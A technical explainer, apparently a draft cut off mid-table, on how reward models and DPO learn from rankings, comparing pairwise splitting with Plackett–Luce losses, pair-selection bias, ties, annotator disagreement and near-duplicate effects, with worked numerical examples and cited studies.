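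Ties can make the Plackett–Luce loss slow to compute. Suppose a judge sorts responses into "good" and "bad" without ordering them within each group. A pairwise loss skips the tied pairs, but the Plackett–Luce probability is a sum over every possible order of the good responses. Three good responses have 6 possible orders, and ten have over 3.6 million. *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* (Ma, Yi and colleagues, 2020) replaces the sum with a numerical integral, so computation grows with the cube of the group's size instead of its factorial. Breaking ties arbitrarily trains the model on an order that the judge never gave.

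Collecting the labels can take more work than any of these calculations. If the judge is a model that reads two responses together, its outputs for one pair can't be reused for another, so labelling a list by comparing every pair takes a number of comparisons that grows with the square of $K$. Liu and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method, although they make these comparisons only once, when they prepare the data. *RewardAnything* (2025) makes the same point about judges and proposes a reward model that reads and scores the whole list together, whose computation grows at most in proportion to the number of responses.

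## What is lost when a ranking is split into pairs?

Splitting a ranking into pairs, called rank-breaking, turns one judgement into several comparisons, which a pairwise loss treats as independent. The full set of pairs preserves the order, but the model may learn less from them than it could because the loss ignores how they are related. If the developer keeps only some of the pairs, the model may even learn the wrong scores, however much data it gets.

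This example assumes that annotators rank according to the Plackett–Luce model, so each response has a true score. (Real annotators depart from the model, which causes separate problems.) A response's strength is the exponential of its score, and the odds that A beats B are the ratio of their strengths. If responses A, B and C have strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the odds that an annotator ranks A above B are 2 to 1, and a good training method should recover that ratio.

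### How InstructGPT used rankings

OpenAI split rankings into pairs to train the reward model for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt in order to collect comparisons faster (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The loss for each prompt was the pairwise logistic loss averaged over all its pairs.

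When OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Each response in a list of $K$ appears in $K-1$ pairs, so a response from a list of nine could contribute to eight updates in that pass. OpenAI fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as one element of a training batch. The model then processed each response once, stopped overfitting, and predicted held-out comparisons much better.

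Dividing each prompt's loss by its number of pairs makes every prompt count equally. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that without this step, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss because they produce more pairs. A list of nine responses would count six times as much as a list of four.

Batching changes when the model sees the pairs, but the loss still treats them as independent, although pairs from one ranking are not.

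### Why the split still finds the true scores

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out what is lost by making this false assumption. They assume the true reward is linear, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a known, fixed list of $d$ features. This is like training only the last layer of a language model. They also assume that annotators rank every response in the list, that the rankings follow Plackett–Luce, and that $K$ is small.

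Under these assumptions they compare two ways to estimate $\theta$ from $n$ rankings. One minimises the Plackett–Luce loss, which uses the full likelihood of each ranking. The other splits each ranking into all its pairs and minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, as OpenAI did. Both estimators are consistent, meaning that they converge to the true parameters as $n$ grows.

Splitting a ranking into pairs gives consistent score estimates because, under Plackett–Luce, A ranks above B with exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, whatever else is in the list. At the true scores, the expected gradient of each pair's loss is therefore zero. Pairs from the same ranking depend on one another, but the expectation of a sum is still the sum of the expectations. The expected gradient of the total loss is therefore also zero, and the expected loss has its minimum at the true scores.

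Zhu and colleagues also prove bounds on the error for a finite number of rankings. Both bounds shrink in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, but the bound for the full likelihood has an extra factor of $K^2$, which is 81 for nine responses. They think this factor probably reflects a loose proof rather than a real advantage for the split, and their result for large samples favors the full likelihood.

Neither the estimator that uses full rankings nor the one that splits them into pairs ensures that the model will pick good responses. The bounds measure errors in $\theta$ only along directions in which the compared responses differed, so either estimate may be badly wrong about a kind of response that rarely appears in the data. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, for any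 number of comparisons above one. A pessimistic estimate avoids this by lowering the estimated reward of responses that the data covers poorly.

### How much precision the split loses

The split loses precision rather than accuracy in the long run. For large $n$, the estimates from both methods scatter around the true parameters in a normal distribution. Zhu and colleagues give the variances, after scaling by $n$, as

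$$V_{\text{full}} = \mathcal{I}^{-1}, \qquad V_{\text{split}} = \Sigma^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[GG^\top]\, \Sigma^{-1},$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the information in one ranking under Plackett–Luce, $G$ is the gradient of the split loss for one ranking, and $\Sigma$ is that loss's average curvature. If the pairs were independent, $\mathbb{E}[GG^\top]$ would equal $\Sigma$ and the second formula would reduce to $\Sigma^{-1}$. A classical theorem guarantees that the full likelihood has the smaller variance.

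A second description of the Plackett–Luce model explains why the pairs are dependent. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, note that one can produce a Plackett–Luce ranking by adding random noise to each score once and then sorting the results, so A's noise affects all of A's pairs. In the example, B beats A in a third of all rankings but in 53% of those in which C beats A, because A's noise was probably low in those rankings. Sampling each pair independently would also produce a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, 14% of the time, which is impossible in a ranking.

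The split also discards part of what a ranking reveals. Rearranging the loss shows this:

$$\sum_{i \succ j} \log\!\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right) = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log\!\left(e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}\right) - \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big(K-\tau(i)\big)\, s_i.$$

Only the last term depends on the judge, and only through each response's rank $\tau(i)$. If several judges rank the same responses, the result depends only on each response's average rank. Correspondingly, Han and Xu (2023) prove in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* that the solution makes each item's average rank equal to the average that the model predicts.

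Suppose one judge ranks three responses "A, B, C" and another ranks them "C, B, A". Every response has an average rank of 2, so splitting the rankings into pairs gives all three the same score. The Plackett–Luce loss makes B about 1.41 times as strong as A or C, because B twice beat the one remaining rival, while A and C each beat two rivals once and came last once.

For real precision this difference is small. Han and Xu's variance formulas simplify when all the strengths are equal, and the ratio of the two variances is then

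$$\frac{V_{\text{split}}}{V_{\text{full}}} = \frac{4(K+1)(K-H_K)}{3K(K-1)}, \qquad H_K = 1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{K}.$$

The ratio is 1 for two responses, 1.06 for four and 1.14 for nine, and approaches 4/3 for very long lists. With lists of nine, the split would need about 14% more rankings to match the full likelihood. The loss can be smaller when the responses have unequal strengths. If judges repeatedly rank the three responses with strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the split raises the variance of the estimated gap between A and B by only 0.5%.

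In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, the full likelihood had a smaller error than the pairwise split, and its advantage was larger with nine responses per list than with four. They drew three-dimensional features and parameters at random and generated between 10 and 500 rankings. The error of both estimators fell as the data grew. In Han and Xu's simulations, the pairwise estimator's standard deviation was only slightly above that of the full likelihood.

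Error bars computed as though the 36 pairs from $K = 9$ equally strong responses were independent judgements will understate the variance by a factor of $(K+1)/3$, or 3.3. Han and Xu's formula for the split corrects for the dependence between pairs and needs only the probabilities of orders among two or three items at a time. The exact formula for the full likelihood goes through every possible order, which takes 720 times as much computation for lists of eight, so Han and Xu recommend the split for practical work on uncertainty. In training, the Plackett–Luce loss for the full ranking takes little computation.

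### Which pairs to keep

The choice of pairs matters more than the choice between the full likelihood and the complete split. The three responses in the example can appear in six orders:

| Ranking | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 × 0.3/0.4 | 0.450 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 × 0.1/0.4 | 0.150 |
| B, A, C | 0.3 × 0.6/0.7 | 0.257 |
| B, C, A | 0.3 × 0.1/0.7 | 0.043 |
| C, A, B | 0.1 × 0.6/0.9 | 0.067 |
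| C, B, A | 0.1 × 0.3/0.9 | 0.033 |

A developer who keeps every pair records "A over B" for the first, second and fifth rankings, which have a total probability of 0.667, and "B over A" for the other three, which have a total of 0.333. The ratio of the two probabilities is 2, as it should be.

Pairing the winner with a random loser also works. A wins 60% of the time and is paired with B in half of those cases, which gives 0.30. B wins 30% of the time and is paired with A in half of those, which gives 0.15, so the ratio is again 2.

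If the developer keeps only adjacent pairs from each ranking, the ratio of "A above B" to "B above A" becomes 1.78. A is directly above B in "A, B, C" and "C, A, B", which have a total probability of 0.517. B is directly above A in "B, A, C" and "C, B, A", which have a total probability of 0.290.

If the developer keeps only the best and worst responses, the pair "A over B" comes only from the ranking "A, C, B", which has probability 0.150. The pair "B over A" comes only from "B, C, A", which has probability 0.043, so "A over B" is 3.5 times as likely as "B over A".

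The same calculation for the other pairs gives this table:

| Pairs kept | A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Winner and a random loser | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Neighbours | 1.78 | 2.69 | 3.72 |
| Best and worst | 3.5 | 3.86 | 13.5 |

The bias arises because the outcome affects whether a pair gets into the data. When A ranks first, B comes last 25% of the time. When B ranks first, A comes last only 14% of the time, because A is strong and usually takes second place. Best-and-worst selection therefore drops a larger share of A's losses to B than of its wins over B, which exaggerates A's lead. Keeping only neighbours understates A's lead, because A is the runner-up in 86% of the rankings B tops, while B is the runner-up in only 75% of those A tops.

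Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, turned this into a general test. A way of choosing pairs is consistent if and only if, among the pairs it keeps, the odds that one item beats another equal the true ratio of their strengths. Keeping all pairs passes, and so does comparing the item in any one position with everything below it. Keeping neighbours passes only if all the strengths are equal. (Their estimator solves a set of linear equations instead of minimising a logistic loss, but the same condition makes the logistic loss's average push zero at the true scores.)

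Khetan and Oh restate the rule in terms of positions. A method that compares a position with any lower position must compare it with every lower position. Best-and-worst selection compares only the top and bottom positions, so it breaks the rule for any list of more than two items.

This applies to the common practice of training on the best and worst of several sampled responses. With three responses whose strengths $w$ sum to 1, the learned strengths are proportional to $w/(1-w)$. The ratios in the last row of the table are therefore consistent with each other (3.5 × 3.86 = 13.5). A Bradley–Terry model can match the selected pairs exactly, and testing it on more pairs from the same procedure won't show that the gaps are wrong. When the pairs are neighbours in the ranking, the ratios are inconsistent, since 1.78 × 2.69 is 4.78, not 3.72, so the fitted scores can't match all of them.

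The harm from this exaggeration depends on how the developer uses the scores. The order of A, B and C is still correct, so a reward model with these scores would make the same best-of-$N$ choice. But in DPO, the size of the gap determines how far the policy moves. With $\beta = 0.1$, the true preference for A over B corresponds to a log-ratio difference of 6.9, but training on best-and-worst pairs raises the target to 12.5, as if the developer had chosen a smaller $\beta$ for that pair.

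One advantage of extreme pairs is that their labels are cleaner. In the example, the stronger response wins in 86% of best-and-worst pairs but in only 76% of all pairs. Experiments on pair selection can test whether this outweighs the bias and the discarded comparisons in a real model. Pairing the winner with a random loser avoids the bias but produces noisier pairs.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues tested the theory on simulated and real rankings. In the simulations, using all pairs was about as accurate as using the full likelihood, and using only neighbouring pairs was clearly worse. On 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the full likelihood converged to the reference values fastest, all pairs came next, and neighbouring pairs did not converge to them. However, the sushi test favours the full likelihood because the reference values were its own estimates from the complete dataset.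 Azari Soufiani and colleagues also point out that Plackett–Luce fits the sushi data poorly, so there was no single set of true strengths that all the methods should recover.

### Incomplete rankings

Annotators often give only a partial order, which leaves some pairs undecided. For example, they may sort responses into good and bad, or report only the worst. The obvious way to split a partial order into pairs, which is to keep every comparison it implies and weight them all equally, is inconsistent for partial orders in general, as Khetan and Oh explain. The error stays above some fixed level even with unlimited data.

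Suppose a judge sorts A, B and C into two good responses and one bad one. The table of six rankings gives a probability of 0.217 that B is the bad one and 0.076 that A is. The first case produces the pair "A over B" and the second produces "B over A", so a model trained on these pairs learns odds of 2.84 to 1 for A over B instead of 2 to 1.

Plackett–Luce builds a ranking from the top, so comparing the response chosen at each stage with all the remaining ones gives the right odds. The bottom response is the one left after all the other choices, and its chance of coming last is not inversely proportional to its strength. A pairwise loss that skips tied responses is therefore quick to compute but biased when the ties are among the responses above the last one.

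Khetan and Oh's remedy relies on separators, which are responses that the partial order compares with every other response and ranks above at least one. In their example, a judge puts *a* above *b* and *d*, *b* above *c*, *c* and *d* above *e*, and *e* above *f*. This implies 13 comparisons. The separators are *a* and *e*, so the method keeps the comparisons of *a* with the five responses below it and of *e* with *f*. It drops the other seven, including the judge's preference for *b* over *c*. The remaining six give consistent estimates as long as all the comparisons for one separator have the same weight.

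Different separators can have different weights, and this choice affects how precise the estimates are. Khetan and Oh derive a weight of

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K-p}$$

for each comparison with a separator in position $p$. There are $K-p$ responses below it, so each separator contributes a total weight of 1. In a complete ranking, every response except the last is a separator. The weighted split then keeps all the pairs but counts each stage of the ranking equally, as the Plackett–Luce loss does.

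In simulations with 1,024 items, where each of 128,000 users ranked their favourites from a list of 128, the weighted pairs were as accurate as the full likelihood, and equally weighted pairs were less accurate. The difference was much larger when lists varied in length. Khetan and Oh combined 1,024 rankings of the top 8 items out of 128 with 81,920 choices of a favourite from a shorter list. When the shorter list had two items, equal weights made the mean squared error about ten times as large, because each long ranking supplied 988 pairs and each short one supplied one, so the short ones had little effect on the estimate.

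InstructGPT's lists also varied in length, though much less. Weighting all pairs equally would make a list of nine count six times as much as a list of four, while OpenAI's loss makes them count the same. Khetan and Oh's weights total 8 for the longer list and 3 for the shorter, a ratio of 2.7. All three weightings are consistent for complete rankings, so the choice between them affects only precision. OpenAI also had to worry about overfitting, which Khetan and Oh's theory doesn't cover because it is about estimating a separate score for each item from many users' rankings.

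This remedy extracts no comparisons from the good-and-bad example, which has no separator because A and B are tied and C has nothing below it. A developer would have to use the slower exact likelihood. The theory also assumes that the form of the partial order is fixed in advance, so it covers a judge who must name exactly two good responses but not one who may call any number of them good.

With little data, an inconsistent method can be more accurate than a consistent one. Khetan and Oh compared their method with a naive one that used the same number of randomly chosen pairs, weighted equally. The naive method's estimates converged to the wrong values as the data grew, but in small samples they could have a smaller error because they varied less.

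### What a ranking is worth to the annotator

The dependence between pairs also limits how much a developer gains by asking for longer lists. Nine responses give 36 pairs, but these contain far less information than 36 separate judgements. For equally strong responses, the variance formulas make it possible to express the value of one ranking as a number of independent comparisons, each a new judgement on two random responses from the same list:

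| Responses in the list | Pairs | Full ranking, Plackett–Luce loss | Full ranking, split into all pairs | Best response only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 |

Under the Plackett–Luce loss, a full ranking of $K$ responses is worth $2(K-H_K)$ pairwise comparisons, where $H_K$ is the $K$-th harmonic number. This value grows roughly in proportion to $K$, while the number of pairs grows with $K^2$. Naming only the best response is worth at most two comparisons, however long the list is.

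Whether ranking saves effort depends on what takes the annotator's time. To rank nine responses, an annotator reads the prompt and each response once. Twelve separate comparisons would mean reading 24 responses and, if the comparisons were made at different times, reading the prompt twelve times. If reading takes most of the time, ranking is much less work. But sorting nine items can take 19 comparisons even with the most efficient method. If the hard part is deciding between two responses already read, the annotator may make 19 decisions to provide only as much information as 12 separate comparisons would.

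The table also assumes that the aim is to score these particular responses. A reward model has to work on new prompts, and one comparison on each of twelve prompts may teach it more than a ranking of nine responses to one prompt, even though the comparisons take longer to collect. InstructGPT's overfitting suggests that reusing the same responses has limited value.

People can also rank only a few items reliably. Zhu and colleagues restrict their theory to short lists for this reason, and cite a recommendation to ask people about no more than seven options. OpenAI exceeded that limit with lists of up to nine. Khetan and Oh mention evidence from crowdsourcing that people compare items in batches more efficiently than they produce full rankings or pick a single best item.

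One compromise is to ask annotators to rank only the top few responses. Ranking the top three of nine is equivalent to about 5.2 independent comparisons under the same assumptions, or 42% of the figure for a full ranking, and the annotator doesn't have to order the six weakest responses. In Azari Soufiani and colleagues' simulations with ten items and 100 rankings, accuracy improved with each additional position the estimator used, up to the seventh.

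## What do the objectives learn when annotators disagree or make mistakes?

If a single Plackett–Luce model generates every ranking, several objectives lead to the same scores given enough data, including the softmax loss on first choices, the pairwise logistic loss on all pairs, and the Plackett–Luce loss on full rankings. Real annotators have different preferences, and they misread, get tired and guess. No single set of scores then fits the data, and each objective leads to a different compromise between the conflicting rankings.

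### Three groups of annotators

Suppose 40% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, B, A. With unlimited data and a free score for each response, training gives these strengths, scaled to sum to 1:

| Data and loss | A | B | C | Learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices, softmax | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.250 | A, B, C |
| Winner and a random loser, pairwise logistic | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.250 | A, B, C |
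| All pairs, pairwise logistic | 0.237 | 0.509 | 0.254 | B, C, A |
| Full rankings, Plackett–Luce | 0.190 | 0.545 | 0.265 | B, C, A |

The softmax loss on first choices ranks A highest because A is the most common first choice, although the other 60% of annotators rank it last. The all-pairs fit ranks B highest because B beats A in 60% of comparisons and C in 75%, for an average win rate of 67.5%, compared with 42.5% for C and 40% for A.

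The order learned here depends on whether the data include information about the responses that didn't come first, not on whether the loss is pairwise or listwise. A pairwise loss on winners and random losers learns the same strengths as the softmax loss, and the Plackett–Luce loss gives the same order as the all-pairs fit. The softmax loss would also put B first if its targets were average win rates, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

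The developer's choice of which pairs to keep now affects the order as well as the gaps. If the developer keeps only the best and worst of each ranking, the order becomes B, A, C. Only the first and third groups then supply comparisons of A with C, and A wins 62% of those, although 60% of all annotators prefer C to A. B never loses in the pairs the developer keeps, so its score rises without limit.

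The Plackett–Luce loss and the all-pairs fit can disagree too. Suppose 52% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 48% rank them C, B, A. The all-pairs fit ranks them A, B, C. The Plackett–Luce loss puts B first, with a strength of 0.41 compared with 0.31 for A, while the softmax loss on first choices puts B last because no annotator ranks it first. Choosing B makes sense if the aim is to avoid giving anyone their least favourite response, but not if it is to give as many people as possible their favourite.

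### Why the all-pairs fit follows average wins

Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of annotators who prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and suppose that every pair appears equally often in the data. The derivative of the expected pairwise logistic loss is then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i} = \sum_{j \neq i} \big[\sigma(s_i - s_j) - p_{ij}\big].$$

Setting it to zero gives

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}.$$

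The left side is the expected number of other responses that response $i$ beats under the model, and the right side is the average number it beats in the data. In the three-group example, B's total is 1.35. The fitted model matches this total but gives B a 68% chance of beating A and a 67% chance of beating C, when the true figures are 60% and 75%.

The condition also determines the order of the responses. Adding one half to both sides, to account for comparing the response with itself, turns the left side into $F(s_i)$, where $F(s) = \sum_j \sigma(s - s_j)$ and the sum covers the whole list. $F$ is the same increasing function for every response, so a response with more average wins must have a higher score. This is the ordering given by the Borda count, in which a candidate gets one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it.

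Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this result for reward models trained on data with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they received. Their proof allows for a penalty on squared scores, which doesn't change the order. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, showed that the equations determine the scores as well as their order. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that DPO follows the Borda count too. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains that if a squared loss replaces the logistic one, the learned score is the average win probability, up to a constant and a choice of scale. IPO, another alternative to DPO, uses this squared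 loss.

The Borda result requires all pairs to be sampled equally often. If pair $(i,j)$ makes up a share $n_{ij}$ of the data, each bracket in the derivative is weighted by $n_{ij}$, so a response's score can depend on which responses it was compared with. The weights don't matter if Bradley–Terry is true, because every bracket is then zero on its own. Otherwise, a response compared mostly with weak ones can be ranked differently than it would be by its average wins. The result also assumes that each response's score can vary freely.

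### What comparisons leave out

The Borda count reflects how many annotators prefer a response but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information makes 80% of users worse off by one unit each and the other 20% better off by ten units each. The average benefit is then 1.2 units, but the response that mentions the grants loses 80% of its comparisons.

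No loss function can fix this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm that sees only such comparisons can always recover the order of the average benefits, even with unlimited data. An algorithm can recover the order when the variation between annotators has the same well-behaved distribution for every response, which covers ordinary random error but not the grant example. Procaccia and colleagues prove that when two annotators each follow Bradley–Terry exactly, any algorithm's estimate of their mean reward can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

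Separate pairs also hide how annotators disagree. If half the annotators rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if all the annotators tossed coins. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because B always comes second when the annotators are divided this way. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds the possibility that annotators are indifferent and the format forces them to choose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work arguing that two-way choices can be insufficient to distinguish groups of annotators, and that three-way or richer feedback is necessary. Even with full rankings, a model with one score per response can't represent both groups' preferences, whatever loss it trains on.

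As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each response a distribution of scores instead of one number. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response to the safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Their categorical model, which spreads each response's score over a fixed set of values, did worse, at 32%. When they judged each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises responses that annotators disagree about, the rate fell to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. They did not test what a policy trained on these scores would write.

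### Near-duplicates and independence of irrelevant alternatives

Luce's choice axiom, the assumption behind the red-bus problem, is also known as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a text version of the problem, in which "dog", "cat" and "feline" are guesses at someone's favourite pet. Adding "feline" shouldn't make anyone less likely to choose "dog", but a softmax with equal scores lowers the probability of "dog" when "feline" is added.

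Near-synonyms are common in text, and they can reverse the preference a reward model learns. Xu and colleagues used the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize to compare short answers from GPT-3.5 with more informative ones from GPT-4. When each query contained one answer of each kind and a large majority preferred GPT-4's, the reward model learned to prefer GPT-4's too. It learned to prefer GPT-3.5's when each query contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, even though a large majority still favoured GPT-4's.

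Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the GPT-4 style and choose at random among its three answers, while the other 30% choose the only GPT-3.5 answer. Each GPT-4 answer is then chosen 23% of the time, so the softmax loss on first choices gives the GPT-3.5 answer a higher score than any of them. The GPT-4 answers would score higher only if support for their style passed 75%.

If the annotators ranked all four answers, with the near-copies in random order, the pairwise logistic loss on all pairs would learn the right odds of 2.3 to 1 for the GPT-4 style. The Plackett–Luce loss would learn about 3.9 to 1, an error in the opposite direction, because the GPT-3.5 answer loses three stages when it ranks last but wins only one when it ranks first. Even if annotators were evenly split, the Plackett–Luce loss would learn odds of 1.5 to 1 for the style with more copies.

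However, pairs don't always give protection. In the three-group example, suppose the list gains B′, a near-copy of B that annotators like exactly as much as B. A beats B, B′ and C 40% of the time each, for a total of 1.2 wins. C beats A 60% of the time but B and B′ only 25% each, for a total of 1.1. A now ranks above C, although C ranked above A before and no annotator's preferences have changed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that near-copies add little new information, but that their number can still affect a Bradley–Terry fit.

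The reversal of A and C violates the voting-theory version of IIA, which requires that how a method ranks two options not depend on a third. Luce's IIA is a different principle, about the odds with which people choose. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tests the voting version on synthetic preferences. With two options, RLHF gave nearly all the probability to the majority's choice, but when a third was added, it gave nearly all of it to the other of the original two. A maximal lottery, which is a probability distribution over responses that no rival beats more than half the time on average, chose the majority's option in both cases.

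Procaccia and colleagues propose a smaller change: giving less weight to responses that resemble others in the data. If B and B′ each count as half a rival, A's total returns to 0.80 and C's to 0.85, which restores the original order. They prove that their weighted fit changes little when someone adds a near-copy. In a case study on one prompt, with language models as annotators, near-copies affected the standard fit much more than the weighted one. The method needs a measure of similarity between responses, and the result depends on how well that measure matches what annotators regard as equivalent.

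### Cycles and transitivity

Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. By symmetry, the all-pairs fit, the Plackett–Luce loss and the softmax loss on first choices all give the three responses equal scores.

No training loss can make a scalar scorer reproduce the cycle, because single scores always put the responses in a transitive order. Listwise training is therefore no cure for intransitive scores, since a scalar scorer never had them. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PreResQ-R1*, make such a claim about a model that rates the quality of images and videos. They argue that predictions can satisfy every pairwise constraint and still violate transitivity, and they add a reward on triplets that "suppresses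 cyclic inconsistencies". But their model gives each image a numerical score, and the triplet reward checks three such scores against three human ratings. Three numbers can't form a cycle. What the reward does is pay 1 if all three pairs are in the right order and 0.3 otherwise, so it gives the same credit for two correct pairs as for none. This extra pressure to get whole triplets right may well help, but not by removing cycles. (The model samples its scores, so it may order the images differently on different attempts, but the reward looks at one set of scores at a time.)

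A judge that reads two responses together and outputs a preference can produce cycles, because its design doesn't require its preference between A and C to be consistent with its preferences between A and B and between B and C. A training term that penalises cycles could therefore affect this kind of model. Tang and colleagues recommend such a judge when the responses have no overall order. Reward maximisation then no longer makes sense, and they point to alternatives such as a Nash equilibrium, in which a policy does at least as well as any rival in direct comparison. A judge that reads and ranks a whole list can't produce a cycle within that list, but it may put A above B in one list and B above A in another.

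### Ties

The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for "equally good", and *TODO* (2024) points out that the standard DPO loss can't use tied pairs. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer A, 10% prefer B and 60% call them tied. Discarding the ties gives A odds of 3 to 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead count each tie as half a win for both sides, which here would give odds of 1.5 to 1 because every tie pulls the two scores together.

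*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses the Davidson model, which makes a tie a third possible outcome. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the strengths of the two responses, A wins, B wins and a tie have probabilities in proportion to

$$w_A, \qquad w_B, \qquad \nu\sqrt{w_A w_B},$$

where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. Ties are most likely when the strengths are equal, so a tie is evidence that two responses are close, while the odds between outright wins remain $w_A$ to $w_B$.

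For listwise losses, *Modeling Label Ambiguity for Neural List-Wise Learning to Rank* proposes ListPL, which avoids committing to one order of tied responses. At each training step, it samples a new ranking from a Plackett–Luce distribution based on the labels and applies the Plackett–Luce loss to that ranking. Two responses with equal labels appear in each order half the time, so over many steps the training favours neither. When labels differ, how often the responses swap depends on the labels' scale. If ListPL used labels of 1, 0.99 and 0 directly as scores, the first two responses would swap almost half the time, as they should, but the first and third would also swap 27% of the time.

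### One response in the wrong place

A single mistake affects the losses differently. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and the model already gives these responses scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The next table shows how much each loss rises if the recorded ranking contains an error:

| Error in the recorded ranking | Pairwise logistic, all pairs | Plackett–Luce | Softmax on first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
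| C and D swapped | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A and B swapped | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| D moved to the top | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| A moved to the bottom | 6.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 |

Reversing a pair raises the pairwise logistic loss by exactly the gap between the two scores, so moving D to the top raises the loss as much as moving A to the bottom. The Plackett–Luce loss rises more when A moves to the bottom, because the annotator then passes over a high-scoring candidate at three stages. Moving D to the top produces an unlikely choice only at the first stage, after which D is removed from the list.

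The softmax loss on first choices ignores mistakes below the top, which helps if annotators choose their favourite carefully and order the rest carelessly. A Plackett–Luce loss that stops after the first $k$ stages is a compromise between this loss and one that uses the full ranking. If annotators order the lower responses at random, the later stages pull the scores of those responses together and add noise to training. Stopping early removes both effects, but it does not help when annotators rank a bad response first.

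Another remedy is to limit how much any one pair can contribute. The logistic loss has its largest gradients on pairs whose labels most strongly contradict the model's scores, and these include many of the mislabelled pairs. Tang and colleagues mention the Savage loss, $1/(1+e^{z})^2$ for a score lead of $z$, which never exceeds 1 and has almost no gradient when the label strongly contradicts the scores. It has proved robust to outliers in classification. However, training with a bounded loss also corrects the model's worst errors slowly, because the loss treats them the same way as annotators' mistakes.

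### Ranked choice modelling

*Beyond Pairwise* tests a bounded loss derived from a Mallows-type model. Such a model assumes one central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. In the version used there, Mallows-RMJ, the probability of choosing a response from a list of $K$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{\phi^{d_i}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{K-1}},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of listed responses above $i$ in the central ranking and $\phi$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the choices vary. With three responses and $\phi = 0.5$, the probabilities are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. Only positions matter, so it makes no difference whether the best response is slightly or vastly better than the next.

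This model doesn't satisfy IIA. The odds of choosing the best response over the worst are 2 to 1 when they are the only two, and 4 to 1 when another response is ranked between them. But the model still doesn't solve the near-duplicate problem. If "cat" is first in the central ranking and "dog" second, the probability of choosing "dog" is 0.33, and it falls to 0.14 when "feline" is ranked between them.

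When an annotator names a single best response $w$, the training loss is

$$-\log \phi(x) \sum_{i \neq w} \sigma(s_i - s_w),$$

with the implicit reward as the score. It is a smoothed count of the responses that the model puts above the winner, and the factor in front gives more weight to prompts on which preferences vary less. An estimate based on entropy stands in for the unknown $\phi(x)$. If D wrongly comes first in the four-response example, the sum pushes D's score up with a strength of 0.35, before this factor, while the logistic loss on the same three pairs pushes with a strength of 2.56. The single-best version is in fact a pairwise loss, since each term depends on two scores. The version for top-$k$ rankings gives higher positions more weight.

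For each training prompt, the experiments sampled several responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ranked them with a reward model. The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4.1-mini compared the trained model's answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard is a set of harder technical prompts.

| Method | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
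|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO, all pairs from the top two | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
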